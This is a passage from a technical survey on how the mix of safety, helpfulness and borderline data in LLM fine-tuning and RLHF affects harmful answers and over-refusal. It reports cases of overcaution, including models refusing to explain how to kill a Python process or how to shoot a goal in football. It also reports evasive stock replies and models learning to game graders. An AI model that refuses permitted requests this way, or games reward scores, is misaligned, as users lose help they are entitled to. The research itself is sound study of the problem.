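However, the model also scored 100% on both over-refusal tests, and a model that gave safe partial answers to every sensitive request would earn the same Useful Safety Rates. The rate of full compliance would settle the question, but the training results don't include it.

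Sorting the harmful prompts is another way to get more from the same amount of data. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides safety data into prompts that contain dangerous information without malicious intent, prompts that have malicious intent without naming anything dangerous, and prompts that have both. The first kind tests knowledge as well as judgement. For example, to respond correctly to both names, a model must know that acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin.

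Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with DPO on about 260,000 general examples and increasing amounts of safety data. As they added safety data, safety on malicious requests soon stopped improving, safety on dangerous information kept rising slowly, and general ability fell. In another experiment, using more than 3,000 malicious requests brought little benefit. They therefore chose 10,000 prompts with dangerous information, 3,000 with malicious intent and 1,000 with both.

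Llama 3 8B safely answered 90% of difficult prompts from the company's search app after training on these 14,000 examples, compared with 78% after ordinary DPO on 60,000. Its average score on general tests was 0.68, compared with 0.60. But the model trained on the larger set scored slightly higher on two public safety tests, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. The 14,000-example run also used a modified loss that concentrates on the most informative parts of each answer, so the sorting may not be the reason for the better result on the company's prompts. Tan and colleagues measured helpfulness with knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, which are poor measures of over-refusal.

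### Whether borderline prompts shift the front

Mixing in borderline prompts usually lowers over-refusal and slightly increases harmful answers. A developer could get the same pattern by using less safety data, so this alone doesn't show that the Pareto front has shifted. Gupta and colleagues describe their mixed models as offering better trade-offs, but on WildJailbreak none of them does better on both measures than the models trained only on hard prompts.

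The mixed model is clearly better than a random blend of two other models. If a developer randomly sends 68% of requests to the 8B model trained on the hardest half and the rest to the original model, the blend gives 5.1% harmful answers on WildJailbreak, the same as the mixed model. But the blend refuses 64% of disguised-looking harmless prompts, while the mixed model refuses 49%.

The result reverses on WildGuardMix. The original 8B model gives harmful answers to 3.2% of the test's harmful prompts, and the mixed model to 2.9%. A blend that sends 10% of requests to the hard-trained model would match that 2.9% while refusing 26% of disguised-looking prompts, compared with the mixed model's 51%. The random-half mixed model does worse than the original on both measures. So the same training can look like a shift on one test and a step backwards on another, depending on how much room for improvement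 the original model left.

Signal detection theory offers another check, which Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied to instructions given to finished models. Let $H$ be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $F$ the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

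where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better, while a lower $c$ means that it is readier to refuse anything. Moving along the front changes mainly $c$, and shifting it raises $d'$. Across 13 models, the instructions changed $c$ much more than $d'$.

López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of political prompts to about 32,000 refusals in the training data. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

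By the formula, $d'$ rose from 1.84 to 2.89. If the model had only become less willing to refuse, with $d'$ unchanged, it would have refused about 54% of the harmful requests. This is good evidence that the model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least on prompts like those used for training. The Arabic study lowered the share of refusals in one model's mix from 30% to 5%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28.1% to 17.7% and refusals of harmful ones from 94.7% to 92.4%, so $d'$ rose only from 2.20 to 2.36.

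Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from a broader set of prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts paired with refusals, both with and without borderline prompts they generated.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (JailbreakV) | XSTest safe prompts refused | SGTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Refusals alone | 81% | 55% | 54% |
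| Refusals and borderline prompts | 74% | 7% | 9% |

The mixed model did better than the starting model on all three tests, which no blend of the first two rows could do. But the improvement on XSTest is only about seven prompts, and a mix with ordinary helpful data might have done as well.

A decisive experiment would run two ratio scans on the same harmful prompts. One would use ordinary helpful data, and the other would replace some of that data with an equal number of borderline prompts. If the second scan gave less over-refusal at every rate of harmful answers, on tests unrelated to either training set, that would show that borderline prompts shift the front. Borderline prompts probably do this for similar requests, but their wider effect is less certain because none of these experiments ran both scans.

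### Building a set of borderline prompts

The harmful training prompts are a good starting point for writing these prompts, because a harmless counterpart can keep their topic and wording. López-Ávila and colleagues had a model turn each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic, and they discarded pairs that drifted off topic. Wu and colleagues instead searched for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. GPT-4o added alarming words, misleading context or strong emotion to a prompt, then combined the variants most likely to draw a refusal. This search finds actual wrongful refusals, though many may be specific to the model used in the search.

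Each prompt must then be checked, since a harmful one would teach the model to answer a harmful request. Wu and colleagues had three people label existing test sets, and they judged 2% of OR-Bench and 6% of PHTest, both generated sets, to be unsafe. At the higher rate, a set of 1,200 prompts would contain 72 unsafe ones. Automated checks can be lenient. Zhang and colleagues told the model that screened FalseReject's prompts to lean towards "safe" in ambiguous cases, and human annotators reviewed only the test set. A developer who reads 150 random prompts and finds no harmful ones can be fairly confident that less than about 2% of the whole set is harmful.

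The harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in length, format and tone as well as vocabulary. If all the harmful prompts are long role-plays and all the harmless ones are short questions, the model can learn to refuse long role-plays. The source of the answers may matter too. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own checked answers to general harmless prompts instead of another model's answers, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and unsafe answers rose modestly. They changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so either could explain the results.

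The test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts, or the developer may only measure how well the model has learned one generator's style. FalseReject, for example, produced a large gain on its own test but a smaller one on OR-Bench. Even OR-Bench was not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues built their prompts partly from it and XSTest. The developer should remove near-duplicates of the test prompts from the training set and also test harmful prompts in the same style, since those are the refusals that borderline data is most likely to weaken.

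No experiment has established the best number of borderline prompts. Li and colleagues got good results with one for every harmful prompt, but the same ratio worked only partly for Gupta and colleagues. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a large effect with one for every six or seven refusals. A developer can start with equal numbers of borderline and harmful prompts and then test a range of ratios here too, perhaps separately for each kind of harm, since Meta used relatively more borderline prompts for the harder risks in Llama 3. The developer needs to set the ratio again for the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

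## Refusals, evasive answers and partial help as training targets

Two developers can train on the same harmful prompts, with the same proportion of safety data, and still get very different models if they teach the model different responses. A bare refusal, a refusal with reasons and a partial answer that omits the dangerous detail can all be safe. The choice affects how often the model refuses harmless requests and how useful it is when it declines.

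### Why early models gave evasive answers

Early in their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their RLHF models gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. By then, the models' harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it.

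Harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. A model could probably score very well on a harmful prompt by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising that the request is harmful. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, because a bare refusal is hard to improve on when people judge answers only by how little harm they do.

The team's data collection method added to the problem. Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harm picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, which let the team explore the models' weaknesses thoroughly. Each choice still identified the better answer, but the conversation continued from the worse one, and the answers became less desirable as it went on. Beyond the first turn, the data did not show the models how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries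 to talk the user out of the plan. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

They partly solved the problem by using a larger fraction of helpful prompts in reinforcement learning. This can make a model less evasive, but the model can't learn a better way to decline if the data contains no examples of one. For future work, they proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead. In early trials, however, people trying to provoke harm found it confusing to pick the least harmful answer and often made mistakes.

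### Refusals with an explanation

In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests but always explains why. They replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model that follows written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered each harmful prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time in light of one of 16 principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, a language model picked the less harmful of two answers, and a reward model learned from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness.

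Safety data made up 73% of the SFT mix, which had four rewritten answers for each of 182,831 harmful prompts and two answers for each of 135,296 helpful prompts. The safety share was 57% in the reward model's comparisons and 53% in the prompts for reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's earlier comparisons had a share of only 27%. Bai and colleagues describe the new model as "virtually never evasive", even though the higher share alone would suggest a more evasive one.

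Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results as Elo scores, which come from a chess rating system where only the differences between scores matter.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 110 | 120 |
| RLHF on human judgements of both goals | 100 | 0 |
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 145 | −50 |

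By the usual Elo formula, a 120-point lead in harmlessness means crowdworkers would prefer the constitutional model's answer about 67% of the time. Its 10-point lead in helpfulness corresponds to 51%. Reinforcement learning used the same prompts for all the models, so a different ratio at that stage can't explain the gap.

Some of the gap comes from how crowdworkers judged the answers. The team had told them to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless, but the RLHF model had learned from older comparisons made without that instruction, which probably rewarded evasiveness. Its harmlessness rating even fell late in training. Yet a separate model that scored harmfulness on an absolute scale gave the RLHF model's answers lower and lower scores as training went on. The Elo scores are therefore good evidence that people preferred the constitutional model's way of declining,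 but weaker evidence that its answers did less harm.

After too much reinforcement learning, the constitutional model could be harsh with users or fall back on new stock phrases, telling them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. The team got better answers by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by training the reward model on the feedback model's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices.

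### How the answer opens

Supervised fine-tuning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can edit the target answers and leave everything else unchanged. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) mixed 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset with 1,024 ordinary Alpaca instructions, so safety examples made up 20% of the mixture. A typical refusal in that dataset contains a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. A language model rewrote the refusals into three versions, one with only the statement, one with only the reason, and one with both. Kim and Kim trained four base models on each version and then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered. The grader counted an answer with any disclaimer as a refusal.

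| Model | Statement only, 256 → 2,048 | Reason only, 256 → 2,048 | Both, 256 → 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 16% | 71% → 70% | 39% → 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% → 41% | 75% → 68% | 49% → 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% → 40% | 68% → 60% | 44% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% → 20% | 65% → 54% | 37% → 34% |

The additional data lowered Llama's compliance by 32 points when the answers were bare statements and by 1 point when they were reasons. Compliance fell by 7 to 11 points in the other three models even with reasons alone, so safety data in this form still adds to over-refusal. But all four models answered more harmless prompts after training on 2,048 reasons than after training on 256 bare statements, so the form of the answer mattered more than an eightfold difference in the amount of safety data.

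Training on reasons alone made the models slightly less safe on direct requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful prompts, they gave harmful answers to up to 12% of prompts, compared with at most 2% for models trained on bare statements. With 2,048 training examples, the rate for models trained on reasons was 4% or less. These models did better than the statement-trained ones on four sets of adversarial prompts. Llama's average harmful answer rate was 20% with reasons and 25% with statements, and Mistral's was 15% with reasons and 27% with statements.

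The length of the reasons doesn't explain the result. Reasons are longer than bare statements, so they make up more of the training tokens. But when Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each reason, Llama answered 74% of the safe prompts.

Much of the drop in compliance seems to come from starting every safety answer the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, before each reason, Llama's compliance fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% it had with a refusal statement in that position. The model probably learns to produce the fixed opening whenever it sees an alarming word, and then continues as it did in training. Using 15 different wordings for the refusal statement raised compliance from 39% to 55%, and moving the statement to the end of the answer raised it to 60%.

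Another experiment tied the effect to single words. Kim and Kim trained on answers that gave only reasons, except that they added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance on 50 harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose one of four other words instead, compliance on those prompts was 88% or 90%.

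The reason itself should be specific. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when each reason named the requested action, and 66% when the reasons used vague phrases like "this kind of behavior". Meta's own chat version of the model was similarly safe and answered 85% under the same strict grading, so these small training sets came close to the results of Meta's full training.

A developer who wants to keep the refusal statement can put the explanation first. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models on 1,800 ordinary and 200 safety examples. Before each refusal, they added a short reflection on the request, written by either the model itself or GPT-4. Llama 2 7B answered 74% of the safe XSTest prompts when trained without reflections, 79% with its own and 92% with GPT-4's. All 15 models refused fewer safe prompts with either kind of reflection.

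They also varied the share of safety examples that included a reflection, from none to all in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the safety share at 10%. Llama 2 7B over-refused less as the share with reflections rose, with no clear loss of safety or general knowledge. One example suggests that mixing examples with and without reflections can produce evasive answers. When asked how to kill a Python process, the model trained without reflections refused. The model trained with reflections in half the examples advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. The model trained with reflections in every example described the request and then answered it.

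Reflections made the models slightly less safe when the models wrote their own. The rate of harmful answers to malicious instructions rose by 1 to 5 points in 12 of the 15 models and fell in one. With GPT-4's reflections, the rate rose in seven models, fell in four and stayed the same in four, with no clear trend. Better explanations therefore seem to reduce over-refusal more, with less loss of safety.

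### Answering the safe part of a request

An explained refusal still leaves the user without help, although the model could safely answer part of many sensitive requests. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has models write their own training answers for such requests. The model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need that might lie behind it, following guidelines based on moral philosophy, including John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others justifies restricting someone's freedom. It then revises its original answer to meet that need. A judge model discards revisions that are no more helpful than the original, and SFT on the rest teaches the model to give such answers directly.

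On new prompts, the judge rated the trained Llama 3.1 8B more helpful than the original 89.7% of the time and less helpful 9.1% of the time. Four other models also improved, but the two Mistral models did not. Training Llama on answers from a much larger teacher gave a lower win rate, 83.4%, so a developer may not need a stronger model to write the answers.

Revising the answer was the essential step. On one set of prompts, Qwen3.5 9B's revised answers beat its original ones 48.5% of the time and lost 7.3%. Results were almost as good without the step that rewrites the prompt, with 49.7% wins and 11.9% losses. Without the step that revises the answer, the model won only 21.3% of comparisons and lost 74.9%. Constitutional AI also relies on a model's revisions of its own answers, but uses them to remove harm.

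Most of the improvement came on the most harmful prompts. Across seven models, before any fine-tuning, the revised answers won an average of 63% of comparisons and lost 21% on explicitly harmful prompts, but won 32% and lost 32% on benign ones. This suggests that SHARD mainly replaces curt refusals with more useful replies, so a developer whose model refuses harmless requests would still need borderline prompts in the mix.

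Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI built partial help into both SFT and reinforcement learning, an approach they call safe-completion training. In SFT, the model learns to choose among three kinds of answer. It answers a harmless request in full. For restricted but permitted topics, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines with a short reason and suggests alternatives.

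This required a different safety policy. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse prompts that seemed to ask for advice on committing a crime. The new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model can describe criminal tactics in broad terms. It must still refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

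### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, Yuan and colleagues multiply the helpfulness score $h$ by the safety score $s$. The invented scores below show when the product gives a different ranking from a weighted sum, $w h + (1-w)s$.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Sum, $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
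| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The product and the equally weighted sum rank the answers in the same order. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7, however, the unsafe answer scores well above the refusal and almost as high as partial help. The unsafe answer scores higher than the refusal at weights above 0.59 and higher than partial help at weights above 0.71. If the model hasn't produced a good partial answer to a prompt, a weight of 0.7 would therefore train it to give the unsafe one. With the product, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

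Multiplying the scores gives less protection against minor violations. An answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.8$ scores 0.72, which beats the fully safe partial answer. The partial answer wins only if the other answer's safety score falls below 0.67. A safe but useless answer also scores zero, so the helpfulness grader has to give substantial credit to a well-reasoned refusal, or the model would learn little from declining a request it can't safely fulfil.

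Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, model graders rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious prompts. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to a reply with safety advice and 3 to one with concrete alternatives.

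Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |

The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Counting each prompt once, the 3-point difference in safety is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. In a similar comparison of two released models, 90% of answers were safe from GPT-5, which was trained on safe completions, against 85% from the older o3. Those models also differ in many other ways.

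The controlled comparison is the best evidence that partial help can improve both harmlessness and helpfulness at the same share of safety data. It doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the two models also learned from different example answers and neither used a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues also tested refusal training with only one amount of safety data. Testing several amounts would show whether another ratio could close the gap.

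### Leaked detail and model graders

A partial answer can omit most of a dangerous procedure and still reveal the critical step. In the controlled comparison, model graders rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which may reflect this problem.

Zhang and colleagues' three-way score for partial answers helps only if someone has checked that those answers are safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a five-point scale for how far an answer fulfils a harmful request. Refusals and answers to a safe version of the request get 1. An answer that essentially refuses but leaks a minor risky detail gets 2, vague or incomplete harmful help gets 3, and complete instructions get 5. A developer could use such a scale to check whether switching from refusals to partial help turns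 some 1s into 2s and 3s.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the remaining unsafe answers are less serious. They had a model grade each one for severity, and safe-completion training shifted the grades from moderate and high harm towards low and negligible harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among the released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts were graded moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

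This answers the worry about typical leaks well, but it is weaker for the most dangerous subjects. The human reviewers had a strong record on general professional tasks, but they weren't required to have specialist knowledge and might have missed a crucial technical detail. The graders also rated each answer separately, so the results don't measure how much someone could learn by combining several partial answers. For subjects where a single leak could do great harm, a developer can set the safety score to 0 for any operational detail, so that the product of the scores rewards only general information or a refusal.

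The other objection is that models do most of the grading. Models score helpfulness and safety during safe-completion training, and they also produced most of the test results. A model can learn to get higher scores without improving, much as the over-trained constitutional model learned its reassuring phrases. Manoranjan and colleagues also used the same judge to select SHARD's training answers and to test the result.

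Both teams checked their graders against human judgments. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the human results matched those of the model graders, but reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour. The SHARD judge matched the human majority on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons. The sample had only 50 comparisons, so the true rates could be more than 10 points higher or lower. Scores from two other judge models also showed the gains in helpfulness, and a separate safety classifier rated 91.5% to 100% of the answers safe, depending on the model and test set.

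Human ratings also depend on the instructions raters get. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated harmlessness differently once the team told them to prefer explanations to evasive answers. A developer comparing kinds of target answer should therefore have people grade a sample from each model, and tell them in advance how to rank a bare refusal against an equally safe refusal that gives a reason.

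## Balancing preference data and prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the balance by deciding how to score the model's own answers and which prompts to train on. Three proportions affect this balance, and a good choice of one doesn't make up for a bad choice of another.

### Three proportions

The share of safety comparisons in the reward model's training data affects how well it scores answers to risky requests. The share of safety prompts in reinforcement learning determines how often those scores change the policy. Some safety prompts call for a refusal, while others, mostly borderline ones, call for a helpful answer. The ratio between these two kinds determines whether training mainly corrects harmful answers or over-refusal.

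Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 prompts, of which 5,000 are safety prompts. If the model should refuse half of the safety prompts and answer the other half, it can be penalised for harmful answers on 2,500 prompts and for needless refusals on 2,500. If it should refuse five for every one it should answer, it can be penalised for needless refusals on only about 833. Safety prompts make up 5% of the data in both cases, but the five-to-one mixture gives a third as many chances to correct over-refusal.

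All of this assumes a sound reward model. If the reward model scores a refusal as highly as a helpful answer, adding more borderline prompts will not reduce over-refusal, because the model being trained earns no extra reward for answering them.

### Llama 2's two reward models

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They argue that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer.

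Each reward model was still trained on both kinds of data. The safety model's mix was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety comparisons. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and public data.

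The table shows how often each model agreed with human judgements. "Clear" pairs are those in which annotators rated one answer significantly better.

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

The specialised model was only slightly better than the helpfulness model on safety and much worse on helpfulness, where it still scored above chance. Bai and colleagues' single-goal reward models, by contrast, fell far below chance on the other goal. The small amount of helpfulness data probably helped keep the specialised model above chance.

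For each answer, Meta used only one of the two scores. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. It used an answer's safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged or the score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. It then rescaled these rewards, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. This rule needs no explicit weight between safety and helpfulness, but the tags and the threshold also affect the balance between them. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore score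 above the threshold and earn a high reward for being helpful.

On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score did not affect the reward. A curt refusal and a useful, safe answer got different rewards only if the safety model scored them differently, so tagging borderline prompts could have encouraged over-refusal.

Touvron and colleagues also compared two versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. Adding the prompts raised safety scores and removed many of the worst answers, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. For example, an early version from before safety RLHF wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, which the final version refused to write. But Meta scored the models with its own reward models and did not include borderline prompts in the comparison. Its separate tests with different amounts of safety data had shown that average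 helpfulness can stay flat while over-refusal rises.

### A reward model that favoured refusals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that a very small amount of badly balanced safety data can spoil a reward model. They started with data that taught only helpfulness and added human judgements on safety prompts. Annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The safety data made up about 3% of the supervised fine-tuning data and 1% of the reward model's data.

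After the first run, the model gave no unsafe answers on the test set but refused every harmless prompt in it. The cause was the imbalance between good and bad refusals within that 1%. Every prompt that deserved a refusal had a highly rated one in the data, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal that annotators had rated poorly. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

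The annotators' instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their answers. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything, and they used it as the human-data model in their main comparison.

NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes such examples from the start. In each pair, the preferred answer is safe. The rejected answer is unsafe if the prompt is harmful, or a needless refusal if the prompt is safe. A model writes these needless refusals using a refusal template. Before training a reward model, a developer can check for OpenAI's problem by counting how often refusals are the preferred answer and how often they are the rejected one.

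### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues' main proposal was to leave safety out of the reward model and score it directly during reinforcement learning. They broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, judges the user or includes disallowed content. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, along with estimates of how well the answer fits the policy overall, are the features $\phi_i$ in the total reward:

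$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

To set the weights $w_i$, they generated four answers of different quality for each safety prompt and ranked them by the policy. For a better answer $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The fit takes the existing helpfulness scores into account. If the helpfulness reward model strongly favours a harmful answer, the rules have to subtract more to put the refusal ahead. The method needed only 518 answers labelled by people, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

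The main runs used 5,871 safety prompts. Human labelers marked 2,679 for a direct refusal, 2,679 for a helpful answer, and 513, which concerned self-harm, for a gentler, empathetic refusal. The rule-based runs used automatic labels instead. Human labels agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as one to answer, so the actual mix of prompts can differ from even a carefully chosen ratio.

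Members of the research team then graded answers from three large models without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts included 283 harmless ones and 70 that the models should refuse.

| Training data and rewards | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

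Even after the repair, the model trained on human safety data refused 15% of harmless prompts. The rule-based model refused 3%, but it gave some unsafe answers. Scores on four general ability tests were similar for all three models.

None of the three models beats another on both measures, but the rule-based model does much better than a blend of the other two. Sending 57% of requests at random to the human-data model and the rest to the helpfulness-only model would match the rule-based model's 97.3% rate of safe answers, but would answer only 90.5% of harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the rule-based method improves on training with the human data as OpenAI had collected it. Mu and colleagues did not test different mixes of human comparisons, so a better mix might have closed some of the gap.

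The rules also helped correct over-refusal. In a smaller model, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusal by about 16 points. OpenAI has since moved to the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, so the recipe is now mainly of historical interest. The problems with the comparisons can still arise wherever a reward model is trained on ranked refusals.

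### A limit of the F1 score

The F1 score in the table combines the percentage of safe answers $s$ and the percentage of harmless prompts answered $u$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s+u}.$$

The helpfulness-only model has an F1 score of 95.8 and the human-data model has 91.7, although the first gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time and the second gave none. A developer who ranked models by F1 would conclude that adding human safety data had made the model worse.

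That conclusion depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a needless refusal. The harmonic mean is lowered by very uneven scores, but when both scores are high it is close to a plain average, which gives equal weight to safety and helpfulness. If a one-point increase in unsafe answers is $k$ times as bad as a one-point increase in needless refusals, the human-data model is better than the helpfulness-only model once $k$ exceeds 2.1, and better than the rule-based model once $k$ exceeds 4.5. The developer of a general chatbot might well put $k$ above 4.5 for advice on violent crime and below 4.5 for mildly rude jokes.

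The choice of prompts can also reverse the ranking. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a set of real conversations, the helpfulness-only model answered safely only 69.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the human-data model and 96.0% for the rule-based one. Combining these rates with the share of relevant XSTest prompts each model answered gives F1 scores of 81.7 for the helpfulness-only model, 97.6 for the human-data model and 97.7 for the rule-based one, so the human-data model is now far ahead of the helpfulness-only model. Reporting both rates for each test avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own value of $k$.

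### Changing the prompt mix

Mu and colleagues also varied the prompts used to train a smaller model. Using more safety prompts made the model safer and improved the style of its refusals, but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A developer whose model over-refuses should therefore probably adjust this ratio before cutting the total number of safety prompts.

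The ratio can also affect one type of refusal. Self-harm prompts were about a quarter as common as harmless ones, and the model answered them in a poor style. Making the two equally common improved the style without worsening the other safety results.

Two further runs by Mu and colleagues show how the prompt mix interacts with the rest of training. When they left safety examples out of SFT and relied on the rules alone, the model was safe but over-refused more. Removing the helpfulness score on safety prompts also increased over-refusal slightly. The second result supports the concern about Llama 2's rule, which also ignored helpfulness on tagged prompts.

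Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller scan of the ratio on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They kept the total at 2,000 prompts and made 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests and half were borderline prompts from OR-Bench. They scored answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts with a general reward model. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the model became safer but refused more of the safe XSTest prompts, and its reasoning grew shorter.

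When training used only harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse almost by default. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it refused, reasoning that the user might want to injure someone.

The scan also provides some of the evidence that the SFT experiments on borderline prompts lacked. Kim and colleagues repeated the runs at harmful shares of 50%, 70% and 90%, leaving out the borderline prompts. At each share, including borderline prompts reduced over-refusal while the model stayed about as safe. This suggests that borderline prompts shift the Pareto front. The test came from a different source than the training prompts, but the result comes from one small model.

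When Kim and colleagues trained on the same prompts with SFT or DPO instead, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety. This suggests that a ratio tuned for SFT may have a very different effect in reinforcement learning. The result doesn't rule out the large effects that earlier scans found in SFT, because every run started from a model that had already learned from 1,000 harmful prompts, and no run had a harmful share below 10%.

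### A recent large-scale recipe

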